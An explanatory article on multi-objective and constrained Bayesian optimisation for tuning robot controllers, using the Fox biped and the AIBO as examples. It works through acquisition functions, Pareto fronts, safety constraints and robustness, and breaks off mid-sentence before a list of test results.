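# Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation of robot behaviour under uncertainty, and the limits of its safety

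## Tuning a robot's behaviour from a few dozen trials

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings for a system when each test takes time, costs money or causes wear. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next test using the model's predictions and an estimate of how wrong they might be. Engineers apply it to structures, drugs and new materials, and to the training of other machine-learning systems. Roboticists mostly use it to tune a controller that already works in principle, by finding values for a handful of adjustable numbers that make the robot walk, fly or grip well. Tuning robots is also difficult because they usually have to do well by several measures at once, such as speed and energy use, and because a bad setting can break the machine or hurt someone near it.

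### A walking robot with four numbers to set

In *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Gaits under Uncertainty*, Calandra, Seyfarth and colleagues report more than 1,800 experiments on Fox, a two-legged robot. Motors drive its hips and knees, and a boom keeps it walking in a circle and stops it from falling sideways. The controller cycles through four states. In each state, every joint bends, straightens or holds still, and threshold angles at the joints determine when the next state begins. The researchers left four of these angles open for tuning. Setting them by hand can take days, partly because only about 1% of the settings considered make Fox walk at all. Another reason is that a setting that worked with one motor may not work with its replacement.

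The controller is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the robot senses into motor commands, and the four angles are its *policy parameters*, written together as θ. A *trial* is one run of the robot with θ held fixed, and it returns a score. Since scores vary from run to run, the *objective* is the average score that a setting would earn over endless repetition. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, write it as

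J(θ) = E[ R(τ) | θ ],

where τ is everything that happens during the run, R(τ) is the score of that run, and E stands for the expected value. Tuning means looking for the θ with the largest J(θ).

Fox's score was its forward speed, averaged over three 12-second runs. The team wanted a robot that walks fast and stays on its feet, and used speed as a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The proxy worked fairly well. Fox fell at once when it scored below 0.1 m/s, fell occasionally between 0.15 and 0.25 m/s, and did not fall above 0.25 m/s. In general, though, a high score on a proxy does not guarantee that the goal has been met.

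Nobody has a formula for the speed as a function of the four angles, or for its slope, which would show whether to increase or decrease each angle. An engineer can only try a θ and measure its score. Searching this way is called *black-box optimisation*. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) points out that an engineer can use it to tune a manufacturer's closed controller without knowing its control law. Trying every combination on a grid would take too many trials, because five values for each of four angles make 625 combinations, and five values for each of eight parameters make 390,625.

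### Predicting the scores of settings nobody has tried

Bayesian optimisation saves trials by means of a *surrogate model*, which is cheap to compute and predicts the scores of untried settings. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*. For every θ it gives a predicted mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ), and it gets both from an assumption about similarity. A function called the *kernel*, k(θ, θ′), sets how strongly the scores of two settings should go together. A common kernel, the one used for Fox, is

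k(θ, θ′) = σ_f² exp( −½ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² / lᵢ² ).

Here σ_f² is the prior variance, the variance expected in the scores before any trial is run. The length-scale lᵢ is roughly how far parameter i must change before the score changes much.

Suppose the robot has completed n trials with scores y. Let K be the table of kernel values between every pair of tried settings, k the list of kernel values between the new setting θ and each tried one, σₙ² the variance of the noise in a score, I the identity matrix and m the mean expected in advance. Then

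μ(θ) = m + kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k.

The mean starts from the prior guess and moves towards the scores of similar settings. The variance starts from its prior value and shrinks more when the trials are more informative about θ. The second formula does not contain the scores y, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on which settings were tried.

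With a single trial, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the observed score is 1.0. For an untried setting whose kernel value with the tried one is 0.6, the posterior mean is 0.6 / 1.25 × 1.0 = 0.48. The variance is 1 − 0.6² / 1.25 = 0.712, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.84. For a more distant setting with a kernel value of 0.1, the mean is only 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.996, almost the prior value of 1. Under the kernel above, 0.6 corresponds to a distance of about one length-scale and 0.1 to a little over two, so one trial gives some information about nearby settings but almost none about the rest of the space.

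The prior must come from a person or from the data. Lizotte, Wang and colleagues, in *Automatic Gait Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression*, tuned the gait of Sony's four-legged AIBO robot with a prior based on an expert's estimate. The expert expected a random gait to reach about 0.15 m/s, and to be within 0.2 m/s of that 99% of the time. When they repeated the search with a prior variance ten times larger, they found an equally fast gait in a very different part of the space. This is reassuring about the search for speed but less so about the model's standard deviations, since the two priors must have led to very different uncertainties for the untried gaits.

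### The loop

The search begins with a few settings chosen at random or spread evenly over the space. Calandra and colleagues used three for Fox. After that it repeats four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the trials so far.
2. Choose the θ that maximises an *acquisition function*, a formula that rates how useful each possible next trial would be.
3. Run the robot with that θ.
4. Add the new score to the data and return to the fitting step.

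A computer can choose the settings for the next trial without running the robot, by using the model to rate thousands or millions of candidates.

The simplest acquisition function is the *upper confidence bound*,

α(θ) = μ(θ) + κ σ(θ),

which rates a setting by its predicted score plus κ standard deviations. A setting can therefore rank highly because the model predicts a good score or because little is known about it. In the one-trial example the choice of κ decides everything:

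| Candidate for the next trial | Mean | Standard deviation | α with κ = 0.5 | α with κ = 2 | α with κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tried setting again | 0.80 | 0.45 | **1.02** | 1.69 | 2.14 |
| Kernel value 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.90 | **2.17** | 3.01 |
| Kernel value 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.07 | **3.07** |

With a small κ, the optimiser repeats settings that worked. With a moderate κ it tries nearby settings, and with a large one it tries settings whose results are highly uncertain. One theoretical formula sets κ = √(2 log(n^(d/2+2) π² / 3δ)) for n past trials, d parameters and a small tolerated failure probability δ. For 30 trials, four parameters and δ = 0.1, this gives a κ of about 5.8, which strongly favours exploration. Stenger and colleagues warn that theoretical values often lead to too much exploration in practice, and they set κ to 2 in their own benchmark.

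On Fox, however, the theoretical recipe did best. In fewer than 30 evaluations it found a fast gait that kept the robot upright, and it reached 0.337 m/s. Grid search reached only 0.148 m/s and random search 0.142, speeds at which the robot could only limp. Expected improvement, a popular acquisition function that rates a setting by how much it should beat the best score so far, reached 0.232. Calandra and colleagues attributed its poor result to the model's fitted length-scales, which were too long and made the search overlook regions it should have explored. The ranking of acquisition functions is weak evidence, because they ran each method only once and a mechanical failure ended the winning run after 57 evaluations. In a simulated benchmark of ten controllers that Stenger and colleagues describe, the upper confidence bound did slightly worse than expected improvement. The gap between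 Bayesian optimisation and grid search is harder to attribute to luck, because noise changed the speeds by at most about 0.04 m/s.

Length-scales that are too long can also make a search unsafe. The model then treats settings far from any tried ones as if they were close, and gives them standard deviations that are too small. A search for the fastest gait would only miss good settings as a result, but one that relies on those standard deviations to avoid damage may run a dangerous trial.

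### Doubt that trials remove and noise that they do not

The standard deviation σ(θ) measures uncertainty about a setting's average score, and more trials reduce it. In the worked example, it falls from 0.45 after one trial of a setting to 0.24 after four and 0.05 after a hundred. But the score of the next run has variance σ²(θ) + σₙ², so its standard deviation never drops below σₙ, which is 0.5 here, however many trials are run. This noise remains because floors, batteries and starting positions differ a little each time.

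This is acceptable to an engineer who cares only about average speed, but it may not be to one who cares about the peak force on a knee joint, because a setting whose average force is well under the limit can still exceed it on a given run. The standard model also assumes that the noise is the same everywhere, which was not true on Fox. The speed of gaits that always worked, or always failed on the first step, varied by about 0.01 m/s between runs, while that of unsteady gaits varied by up to 0.04 m/s, and some of these were occasionally very fast. Averaging three runs reduced the problem, but it can also hide an occasional fall, since the average may still look good.

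### Several objectives

Lizotte and colleagues tuned the AIBO twice, once for speed and once for smoothness, which they measured by how steadily the robot kept its camera on a landmark. This produced a fast gait and a smooth gait, but didn't show what compromises were possible between them. Users often need such compromises. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, compared a repertoire of four-legged gaits across terrains, speeds and measures of performance, and found that every gait performed best under at least one combination of these.

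A weighted sum combines two objectives into one, but choosing the right weights beforehand usually requires knowing what the trade-off looks like before measuring it. The alternative is to look for every sensible compromise and choose afterwards. A setting *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose gait A scores 0.40 m/s for speed and −8 for smoothness, gait B scores 0.30 m/s and −5, and gait C scores 0.28 m/s and −9, where higher is better for both objectives. A and B both dominate C, so nobody who cares only about speed and smoothness has a reason to pick C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The outcomes that nothing dominates form the *Pareto front*, and many algorithms measure progress by its hypervolume, the area or volume of outcomes that the front dominates.

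Dominance applies to average scores, and the robot supplies only noisy ones. A lucky run can put a mediocre gait on the apparent front.

### Three kinds of constraint

Some requirements are limits, and going further below them brings no benefit. These limits differ in when they apply and in what the robot reports when it breaks one.

In *constrained optimisation*, only the final policy has to respect the limit. An engineer tuning a walker for speed might require that the chosen gait keep motor current from exceeding a set value. A few trials above that value waste electricity but do no harm, and they help show where the boundary lies. The usual method fits a second Gaussian process to the measured current and favours settings that will probably keep it within the limit. Because the measurements are noisy, Stenger and colleagues require the final policy to stay within the limit with at least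 a chosen probability.

*Safe optimisation* extends the requirement to every trial. The standard example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, because a badly tuned position controller can fly it into a wall early in the search, and the damage may end the trials. The search has to start from a setting already known to be safe and work outwards. The SafeOpt algorithm does this by trying only settings whose predicted bounds stay within the limit. An intermediate version allows a limited number of failures.

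A *crash constraint* is a constraint observed only through whether the trial finished. If a legged robot starts to thrash and the operator hits the emergency stop, the data show only a failure, with no speed. Recording a very bad score instead creates an abrupt drop in the data, which a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits poorly. The need for such a constraint depends on the set-up. When Fox fell, the trial still produced a low speed, so Calandra and colleagues could account for falls in the objective instead of treating them as a constraint. The optimiser therefore had no limit on how often Fox could fall, and Fox fell repeatedly.

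### Why about ten parameters

The main limit is that a trial informs the model only about settings within a length-scale or two, and the number of such neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The standard way of solving the equations also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of trials, though this hardly matters with only tens of trials. Most of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed tuned fewer than ten parameters.

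The limit of ten parameters is more a convention than a hard limit. Lizotte and colleagues tuned 15 parameters on the AIBO and reached their best speed after 120 observations, which took about two hours of robot time. Antonova, Rai and Atkeson tuned 16 parameters in simulation in under 100 trials in *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion* (2016), but they first had to build knowledge of healthy walking into their measure of distance between settings.

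Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe a trade-off between a small policy that is easy to search and a larger one that can express good behaviour. With very few parameters, even the best setting may fall well short of what the robot could do, and the search doesn't show how far short. When Calandra and colleagues tuned four more parameters on Fox, the motor voltages, its speed rose to 0.45 m/s and it walked for two minutes without falling. The search needed 80 evaluations, though, and it took most of the first 60 to find that the hip motors had to have enough voltage to swing a leg.

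Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters by trial and error, so the network can learn behaviour that no engineer built into it. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025), learning a stable two-legged gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would take months of continuous running on a real machine. An interaction is usually a single control step, much shorter than a trial, so it is fairer to compare robot time. Fox's 80 evaluations, each consisting of three 12-second runs, add up to about 48 minutes of walking.

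In practice, reinforcement learning gathers its months of experience in simulation, where they take little real time. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card by simulating thousands of robots in parallel, then ran the policies on the real machines. Where a good simulator exists, learning speed is therefore not a reason to choose Bayesian optimisation. It is useful when only the real robot gives trustworthy scores, or when a conventional controller is already good enough and only its last few parameters need tuning. Bayesian optimisation can also tune the settings of a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

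### From 1964 to safe tuning

The method is much older than its use on robots. Stenger and colleagues trace it back at least to Kushner, who in 1964 proposed testing the point most likely to beat a target. In 1974 Močkus proposed expected improvement, which also accounts for the size of the gain. The first hardware application they know of in control or robotics came in 2007, when Lizotte and colleagues tuned the AIBO. In 2013 Tesch and colleagues used the method to tune a robot's gait for several objectives at once, and in 2016 Berkenkamp and colleagues applied safe optimisation to quadrotors. Multi-objective and safe optimisation have mostly been studied separately. Of the 110 hardware studies, all published by 2025, 57 used the plain method with one objective and no learned constraints, 16 used safe exploration and seven had several objectives, with no overlap between the last two groups.

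## How the next trial is chosen with several objectives and constraints

The upper confidence bound works only once someone has picked κ. *Expected improvement* avoids that choice, and many of the rules for several objectives grew out of it. Let J* be the best average score so far. A new setting θ that turns out to average J(θ) improves on it by J(θ) − J*, or by nothing if it does worse. The Gaussian process gives J(θ) a normal distribution with mean μ(θ) and standard deviation σ(θ), and averaging the improvement over that distribution gives

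EI(θ) = (μ(θ) − J*) Φ(z) + σ(θ) φ(z), with z = (μ(θ) − J*) / σ(θ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the standard normal density at z. The term with Φ accounts for the predicted margin over J*, and the term with φ raises the score of trials whose outcomes are more uncertain.

For the robot in the earlier example, which has completed one trial, we set J* to 0.80, the predicted mean of the setting it tried. Repeating that setting has an expected improvement of 0.18. The neighbouring setting, with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 0.84, has an expected improvement of 0.20, and the distant setting, with mean 0.08 and standard deviation 1.00, has 0.14. The optimiser therefore tries the neighbouring setting, as it did under the upper confidence bound with κ = 2.

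### The trouble with fixed weights

Suppose a walking robot has two objectives, speed and smoothness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An engineer could combine them into w × speed + (1 − w) × smoothness and apply the same formula. If the best gaits so far score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), the fast gait has the higher total for every w above 0.5, and the smooth gait for every w below it. An engineer who starts with w = 0.6 has already chosen the fast gait, without knowing how much smoothness that sacrifices. If the engineer changes w later, the old trials are still usable because both scores were recorded, but most of them will lie in the part of the search space that suited the old w.

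Some compromises never have the highest weighted total, whatever the value of w. A gait at (0.55, 0.45) is on the Pareto front, because neither of the other two matches it on both objectives, and a user might well prefer it. But at w = 0.5 its total is 0.50, against 0.55 for each of the others, and at every other weight at least one of them beats it.

ParEGO, a method from 2006, deals with both problems by drawing new random weights before each trial and scoring a setting mainly by its worst weighted objective, minᵢ wᵢ (Jᵢ − rᵢ), where r is a poor outcome used as the zero point. With r at (0, 0) and weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the middle gait scores 0.25 and the other two score 0.17 and 0.18. *Simple Extensions of Single-Objective Acquisition Functions and Hedge Strategies* (Sheikh, 2026) describes such methods as simple but warns that they depend heavily on how the user scales the objectives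 and can cover a complicated front unevenly.

### Measuring progress by area

Hypervolume does without weights. With two objectives, draw a rectangle from a fixed reference point r to each outcome on the front. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together:

HV(P; r) = area of the union of the rectangles [r, v], for all outcomes v on the front P.

For the front {(0.8, 0.3), (0.4, 0.7)} and the reference point (0, 0), the rectangles have areas of 0.24 and 0.28 and overlap by 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.40.

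Suppose there are two candidates for the next trial. Candidate B is certain to yield (0.6, 0.6), which adds a block from 0.4 to 0.6 in speed and from 0.3 to 0.6 in smoothness, a gain of 0.06. Candidate C yields either (0.9, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.2), with equal probability. The first outcome would add 0.18 and the second nothing, so the expected gain is 0.09. C's mean outcome, (0.6, 0.4), would add only 0.02. An optimiser that uses only predicted means would therefore choose B, while one that averages the gains over the possible outcomes would choose C.

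This average is the *expected hypervolume improvement*,

EHVI(θ) = E[ HV(P ∪ {J(θ)}; r) − HV(P; r) ],

where J(θ) now stands for the whole list of average scores. It favours C because a bad outcome counts as zero and never as a loss. That is reasonable if a bad gait only wastes a minute, but a fall that bends a leg also counts as zero.

The choice of reference point r still introduces a preference. B's gain does not depend on r, because the two known gaits bound B's block on both sides. But a very smooth, slow gait at (0.2, 0.9) would add 0.04 when r is (0, 0) and 0.24 when r is (−1, 0), so moving the reference point can make the search favour the extremes of the front over its middle. In its tests, *Converge Then Diversify* (Jiang, Huang and Li, 2026) places r a tenth of the observed range beyond the worst observed scores, which is a convention and does not represent any user's preference.

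An exact formula for EHVI exists when the surrogate models of the objectives are independent and the robot runs one trial at a time. Otherwise the computer draws many possible outcomes from the models and averages their gains. *Uncertainty-Aware Search Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Belakaria, Deshwal and colleagues, 2020) argues that EHVI can stick too closely to settings that already look good. *Improved max-value entropy search for multi-objective bayesian optimization with constraints* (Fernández-Sánchez, Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) argues that it explores too much and runs many trials at the edges of the parameter space. These claims cannot both be true of EHVI in general. The 2023 paper also argues that once the models are fairly certain, hardly any sampled outcome beats the front, so the estimated gain is exactly zero over most of the space and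 has no slope for the computer to follow.

### Lucky runs on the front

The calculation above treats the observed scores on the front as exact, including those from lucky runs. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, tested ordinary EHVI on a function with noise of 5% of each objective's range. Some points looked optimal only because of noise, and EHVI used its trials trying to improve on them, so the resulting front was clumped and offered few real choices. Replacing each observed score with the model's mean prediction did not prevent the clumping.

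Their *noisy expected hypervolume improvement* treats the front itself as uncertain:

NEHVI(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σₜ [ HV(Pₜ ∪ {Jₜ(θ)}; r) − HV(Pₜ; r) ].

The computer draws N samples, each a plausible set of true averages for all the tried settings and the candidate. For each sample, it works out the front Pₜ that the tried settings would have if those averages were true, and measures how much the candidate would add. The tried settings stay the same while the computer compares candidates, so it can compute the N fronts once per trial and reuse them, which makes the method fast enough to be practical.

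In the example, suppose the fast gait was measured at 0.8 but its true speed is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. If it is 0.5, the old front covers only 0.31, B would add 0.09 and C would add 0.135 on average. Averaging over both cases gives a gain of 0.075 for B and about 0.113 for C. Both gains are larger than before because the old front may cover less than first assumed.

In every sample, a setting that has already had a trial lies on or below Pₜ, so under the formula repeating it adds nothing. On hardware, this means the rule never repeats a gait to check whether its good score was luck, and further information about that gait can come only from trials of similar ones. An engineer who wants to confirm a gait before relying on it has to schedule the repeats separately.

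Earlier researchers had doubted that modelling noise was worthwhile, and one group recommended ignoring it. Daulton and colleagues found that modelling it gave clear gains on two artificial functions, a video-streaming controller and a vehicle design problem. However, the version that uses mean predictions often performed almost as well, and in every problem except the streaming one they gave the optimiser the true noise level, which nobody tuning a robot knows at the start.

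### Multiplying by the chance of staying within the limit

Let g(θ) be a constrained quantity, such as the average peak force on a knee, and λ its limit. A Gaussian process fitted to the measured forces gives

PF(θ) = Pr( g(θ) ≤ λ ) = Φ( (λ − μ_g(θ)) / σ_g(θ) ),

the *probability of feasibility*. The usual way of handling constraints is to multiply the acquisition function by it. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to Schonlau and colleagues in 1998 and to Gardner and colleagues, whose 2014 version *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder* (2025) sets out for one objective. Before any trial has met the constraints there is no feasible score to improve on, and the optimiser can simply maximise PF.

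Suppose the limit is 100 newtons, and the model predicts 87 for B and 105 for C, each with a standard deviation of 10. The probabilities are then about 0.9 and 0.3, and the choice flips:

| Candidate | Possible outcomes | Expected gain in hypervolume | Probability of feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.6, 0.6) for certain | 0.06 | 0.9 | **0.054** |
| C | (0.9, 0.6) or (0.3, 0.2) | **0.09** | 0.3 | 0.027 |

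The rule is less cautious than this flip suggests. C would win again if its probability of feasibility rose above 0.6, which still leaves a 40% chance of overloading the knee. If C were sure to give its good outcome, its gain would be 0.18 and the two products would be equal, even with a 70% chance of breaking the limit. A large enough gain can outweigh any risk of breaking the limit short of certainty. The formula also leaves out the size of the violation, so 101 newtons and 300 newtons count the same.

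Constrained optimisation can accept repeated trials like B, but even these are too risky for safe optimisation. Ten independent trials, each with a 0.9 chance of meeting the constraint, all meet it only 35% of the time. The 0.9 also applies to B's average force, not to a single run. If single runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 newtons, the chance that B's next run stays under the limit is about 0.82.

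Choosing the final policy is a separate step from choosing the next trial. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) recommends the setting with the largest μ(θ) × PF(θ), the predicted score times the probability of feasibility. This rule fails when scores are negative, such as a smoothness score of −8, because multiplying a negative score by a small probability raises it. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) instead recommends the setting with the best predicted score among those whose probability of feasibility is at least 1 − δ, for a small, user-chosen δ.

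### When speed and force rise together

The product also assumes that the gain in speed and the violation of the force limit are independent, and C's value of 0.027 is correct only if they are. On a robot they are often related, because a faster gait usually puts more load on the knee. If C's 30% chance of staying within the limit occurs entirely with its bad outcome, C cannot give a useful feasible result and its true value is 0. If that 30% occurs entirely with the good outcome, its value is 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054, the same as B's.

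When several constraints are modelled independently, the overall probability of feasibility is the product of their separate probabilities, so two constraints that each have a 0.9 probability of being met give 0.81. The true probability could be as high as 0.9, if the two constraints are always violated together, or as low as 0.8, if they are never violated together.

A correlated surrogate model represents these links directly. One common form uses the kernel

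k((θ, i), (θ′, j)) = Bᵢⱼ k(θ, θ′),

where i and j label the measured quantities and the table B, which the computer fits to the data, states how strongly they move together. If every trial measures every quantity without noise, this kernel gives the same separate predictions as independent models with the same k. It changes the joint prediction, for instance how likely it is that a gait is both fast and within the limit. With noisy or missing measurements, it also lets data on one quantity sharpen the predictions of another.

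Correlated models have more parameters to estimate from a few dozen trials, and a wrong correlation may be worse than none. Most methods keep the models separate. The integral formula for EHVI in *Energy-aware frugal Bayesian optimization* (2026) implicitly assumes independent objectives. Sampling removes that restriction. Daulton and colleagues point out that NEHVI can use correlated models, but they fitted independent ones in their experiments, which therefore provide no evidence that modelling correlation helps. To benefit from correlation under constraints, an optimiser would also have to sample scores and forces together and count a gain only in the samples that meet the force limit, instead of multiplying two separate averages.

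### Choosing a trial for what it would reveal

Entropy-based methods value a trial by how much it should tell the designer about the Pareto front. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a normal distribution with variance v it equals ½ log(2πe v). MESMOC+, the method of Fernández-Sánchez and colleagues, looks for the setting whose results y would most reduce the entropy of the feasible front P*. The entropy of a whole front is very hard to compute, so they use the fact that y tells as much about P* as P* tells about y, and turn the calculation round:

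α(θ) = H(y | D, θ) − E[ H(y | D, θ, P*) ],

where D is the data so far and H is entropy. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Draw a random function from each Gaussian process, for the objectives and the constraints, and find the feasible front these functions would have. This needs no robot.
2. Assume that front is the true one. Any result at θ that met the constraints and beat the front is then impossible, which narrows the prediction at θ.
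3. Average the narrowing over many sampled fronts, and run the setting where it is greatest.

The choice of trial depends heavily on details of the approximation. An older method, MESMOC, ruled out an outcome only if it exceeded the front's best value for some single objective. With a front of (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would allow (0.7, 0.7). Neither point dominates that outcome, so if it were achievable, it would have been on the front. MESMOC+ avoids this error, but its first version scored trials by how much they reduced the logarithm of the variance. Cutting a variance from 0.00001 to 0.000001 changes its logarithm by 2.3, so trials next to settings with well-known results could score highly. The revised formula uses the absolute reduction in variance instead.

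MESMOC+ has one term for each objective and each constraint, so it can also choose which quantity to measure. This helps when a quick simulation can show whether a joint would break but measuring speed requires a real robot. It helps much less when one run measures speed, energy use and force together. *Bayesian Optimisation* develops the same idea, choosing which quantity to measure next, for one objective with several constraints.

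The evidence on how well entropy methods perform is mixed. Fernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that MESMOC+ performs about as well as the best older entropy methods with less computation. Daulton and colleagues found that three earlier entropy methods, not including MESMOC+, performed worst in their noisy tests. As for safety, the formula does not penalise a trial for breaking a constraint. It may even give a high score to a run near the limit, since that run would show where the limit lies.

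### The most uncertain of the promising settings

USeMOC, which Belakaria, Deshwal and Doppa (2020), in *Uncertainty aware Search Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Constraints*, present as "uncertainty-aware", splits the decision in two. It gives each objective its own ordinary acquisition function, such as expected improvement. A genetic algorithm then searches the models, at no cost in trials, for settings that offer the best trade-offs among these acquisition values and that should meet the constraints. From this candidate set, USeMOC runs the setting with the largest uncertainty box,

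U(θ) = Πᵢ [ (μᵢ + βσᵢ) − (μᵢ − βσᵢ) ] = Πᵢ 2βσᵢ(θ),

where β is the number of standard deviations on each side of the prediction. Every candidate shares the same β, so its value cannot affect which of them has the largest box. Only the product of the standard deviations matters. A candidate with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.2 beats one with 0.1 and 0.3, and a candidate whose speed the model already knows almost exactly has little chance, however uncertain its smoothness.

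For a constraint with its own surrogate model, USeMOC checks only that the predicted mean meets the limit and ignores the uncertainty of the prediction. With a normal distribution, this is the same as requiring a probability of feasibility of at least one half. The check would exclude C, at 105 newtons, but accept a setting with a predicted force of 99 newtons and a standard deviation of 20, whose probability of meeting the limit is only slightly above one half. The second stage may make this worse, because settings with uncertain scores tend to lie far from past trials, where predictions of force are also uncertain.

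Belakaria and colleagues tested USeMOC on the simulated design of a voltage regulator with 32 variables and nine objectives. USeMOC matched the final quality of three rival methods with at least 90% fewer simulations. This is strong evidence that the search is efficient on that circuit, but little evidence of how it would handle constraints on a robot. One constraint in the test was a known formula and the others were limits on the objectives, so none needed a separate model of something like force or damage.

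Sheikh builds the candidate set in much the same way, but in the second stage picks the setting whose predicted mean would add the most hypervolume. B would add 0.06 at its mean and C would add 0.02, so this rule would choose B, whereas USeMOC would choose C because it is more uncertain. On Sheikh's benchmarks, the simpler approach matched or beat more elaborate methods, which suggests that the exact acquisition formula matters less than the amount written about it implies.

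### Fewer trials and rarer successes

Recent work has questioned whether an optimiser should follow one rule throughout. With very few trials, a search that tries to approach the whole front at once may find gaits that are well spread but mediocre. Jiang and colleagues first drive the search to a single point on the front, using expected improvement with fixed, equal weights and a worst-objective score like ParEGO's. When the largest expected improvement falls below 0.0001, they switch to EHVI and spread out along the front. The fixed weights are less of a problem here because they determine only where on the front this spread begins. Across 446 comparisons with other methods, this approach did significantly better in 72.9% of cases and significantly worse in 6.1%, with the clearest advantage when few trials were allowed. Robot tuning usually allows few trials, so the result is relevant,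 though the test problems were formulas and engineering designs.

With constraints, the optimiser also has to divide its trials between finding feasible settings and improving the front. Sinha, Hardcastle and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio-Based Constrained Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Materials Design*, show that a fixed rule can do this badly. They searched 40,553 candidate alloys, of which only 18 were both feasible and Pareto-optimal. Rules based on EHVI and on upper confidence bounds each used up their budgets without finding any alloy that met the constraints. Maximising the probability of feasibility found feasible alloys, but on some other problems that rule kept choosing feasible designs that barely improved the front.

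Sinha's team used a controller to switch between rules for choosing the next trial during the search. They tested two versions, a statistical algorithm and a group of language-model agents that generated arguments for different rules. Both performed close to the best fixed rule on each measure, although on the alloys they did only modestly better than seeking feasibility alone. The statistical controller still depended on a fixed weighting, because the team set its reward at 70% for feasibility and 30% for hypervolume.

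Other designs change how the optimiser represents the constraints. Sinha's team describes COMBOO, which confines the search to settings that an optimistic estimate allows. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* proposes approximating the feasible region as a geometric shape instead of estimating feasibility separately at each setting.

### Policies that must survive small errors

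A setting that scores well in trials can perform poorly when motors wear, sensors drift, or the robot does not reproduce its parameters exactly. *Robust policy search for robot navigation with stochastic meta-policies* (Garcia-Barcos and Martinez-Cantin, 2020) illustrates this with a rover that can take a short route close to obstacles or a longer one farther from them. The short route scores better if the rover follows it exactly, but small deviations cause collisions that make its average score worse than the longer route's.

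Their remedy is to optimise the average score over likely errors ξ,

J̄(θ) = E[ J(θ + ξ) ].

The method estimates the robust score on the surrogate model, using a few well-placed points around θ, because estimating it on the robot would take many more trials. With d parameters, it uses 2d points around θ and θ itself, which gets almost no weight under the recommended settings. Suppose there is one parameter, and a gait scores 1.0 exactly on target but 0.2 at one standard deviation of error on either side. Its robust score is about 0.2. A gait that scores 0.7 on target and 0.65 on either side has a robust score of about 0.65, so it is preferred.

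This averaging helped in tasks where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, but on the rover it did no better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A robust objective depends on how accurately the model has learned the surface around θ, and on the rover the model had become biased and the optimiser kept testing nearly identical routes. Performance improved when the team chose the next setting at random, with higher-rated settings more likely, instead of always running the top-rated one.

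A design with a good average score can also, on rare occasions, fail badly. Daulton, Cakmak and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise*, instead look for scores that a design will reach on all objectives at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Treating the objectives separately is too optimistic, because a gait that is fast enough in 90% of cases and smooth enough in 90% may be both in only 80%. Searching for these joint guarantees directly is slow, but the team proved that, under mild conditions, each one corresponds to a particular set of weights in a single score, which is set by the worst weighted objective. Their method draws random sets of weights and, for each set, maximises the score that a design reaches with the chosen probability.

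On a disc-brake design problem with errors of up to 5% of each parameter's range, a design that was optimal without errors met a target specification only 58.2% of the time, while a robust design met it 95.3% of the time. The errors hardly affected the objectives, but the ordinary design was so close to the limits of several constraints that small errors pushed it over them. Tuned robots are likely to have the same weakness, since the fastest gait under a force limit will often be one that nearly reaches it. The method requires the user to know how the errors are distributed, and it assumes that the trials can run without errors, as in a simulator. Garcia-Barcos and Martinez-Cantin address the harder case in which errors also disturb the trials.

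### Trials that return no score

Every rule so far needs a measured force or current, even from a failed trial. Under a crash constraint, a failed trial gives no such measurement. Inventing a bad score for it distorts the model, and somebody has to choose that score. A classifier that learns only whether each trial finished or failed needs no invented score, but it ignores how close each successful trial came to the limit.

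Marco and colleagues combine both kinds of information in one Gaussian process for the constrained quantity g, with an unknown failure threshold c. A successful trial gives a measured value of g, which must lie below c, while a failed trial shows only that g was above c. These inequalities make the exact calculation intractable, so the method approximates the result with a normal distribution and estimates c along with the length-scales. The probability of success is then Φ((c − μ_g) / σ_g), which the optimiser multiplies by expected improvement as before. The model of the objective excludes failed trials.

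Successful trials show that c is above the largest value measured so far, but failed trials give no measurement that would put an upper limit on it. The upper end of the estimate therefore depends on the kernel and on the prior for c. In the team's tests, the estimates were slightly too high on average, which makes dangerous settings look a little safer than they are.

Those tests used three standard functions, with a constraint that made half of the space unsafe. Over 100 trials, the share that met the constraint was:

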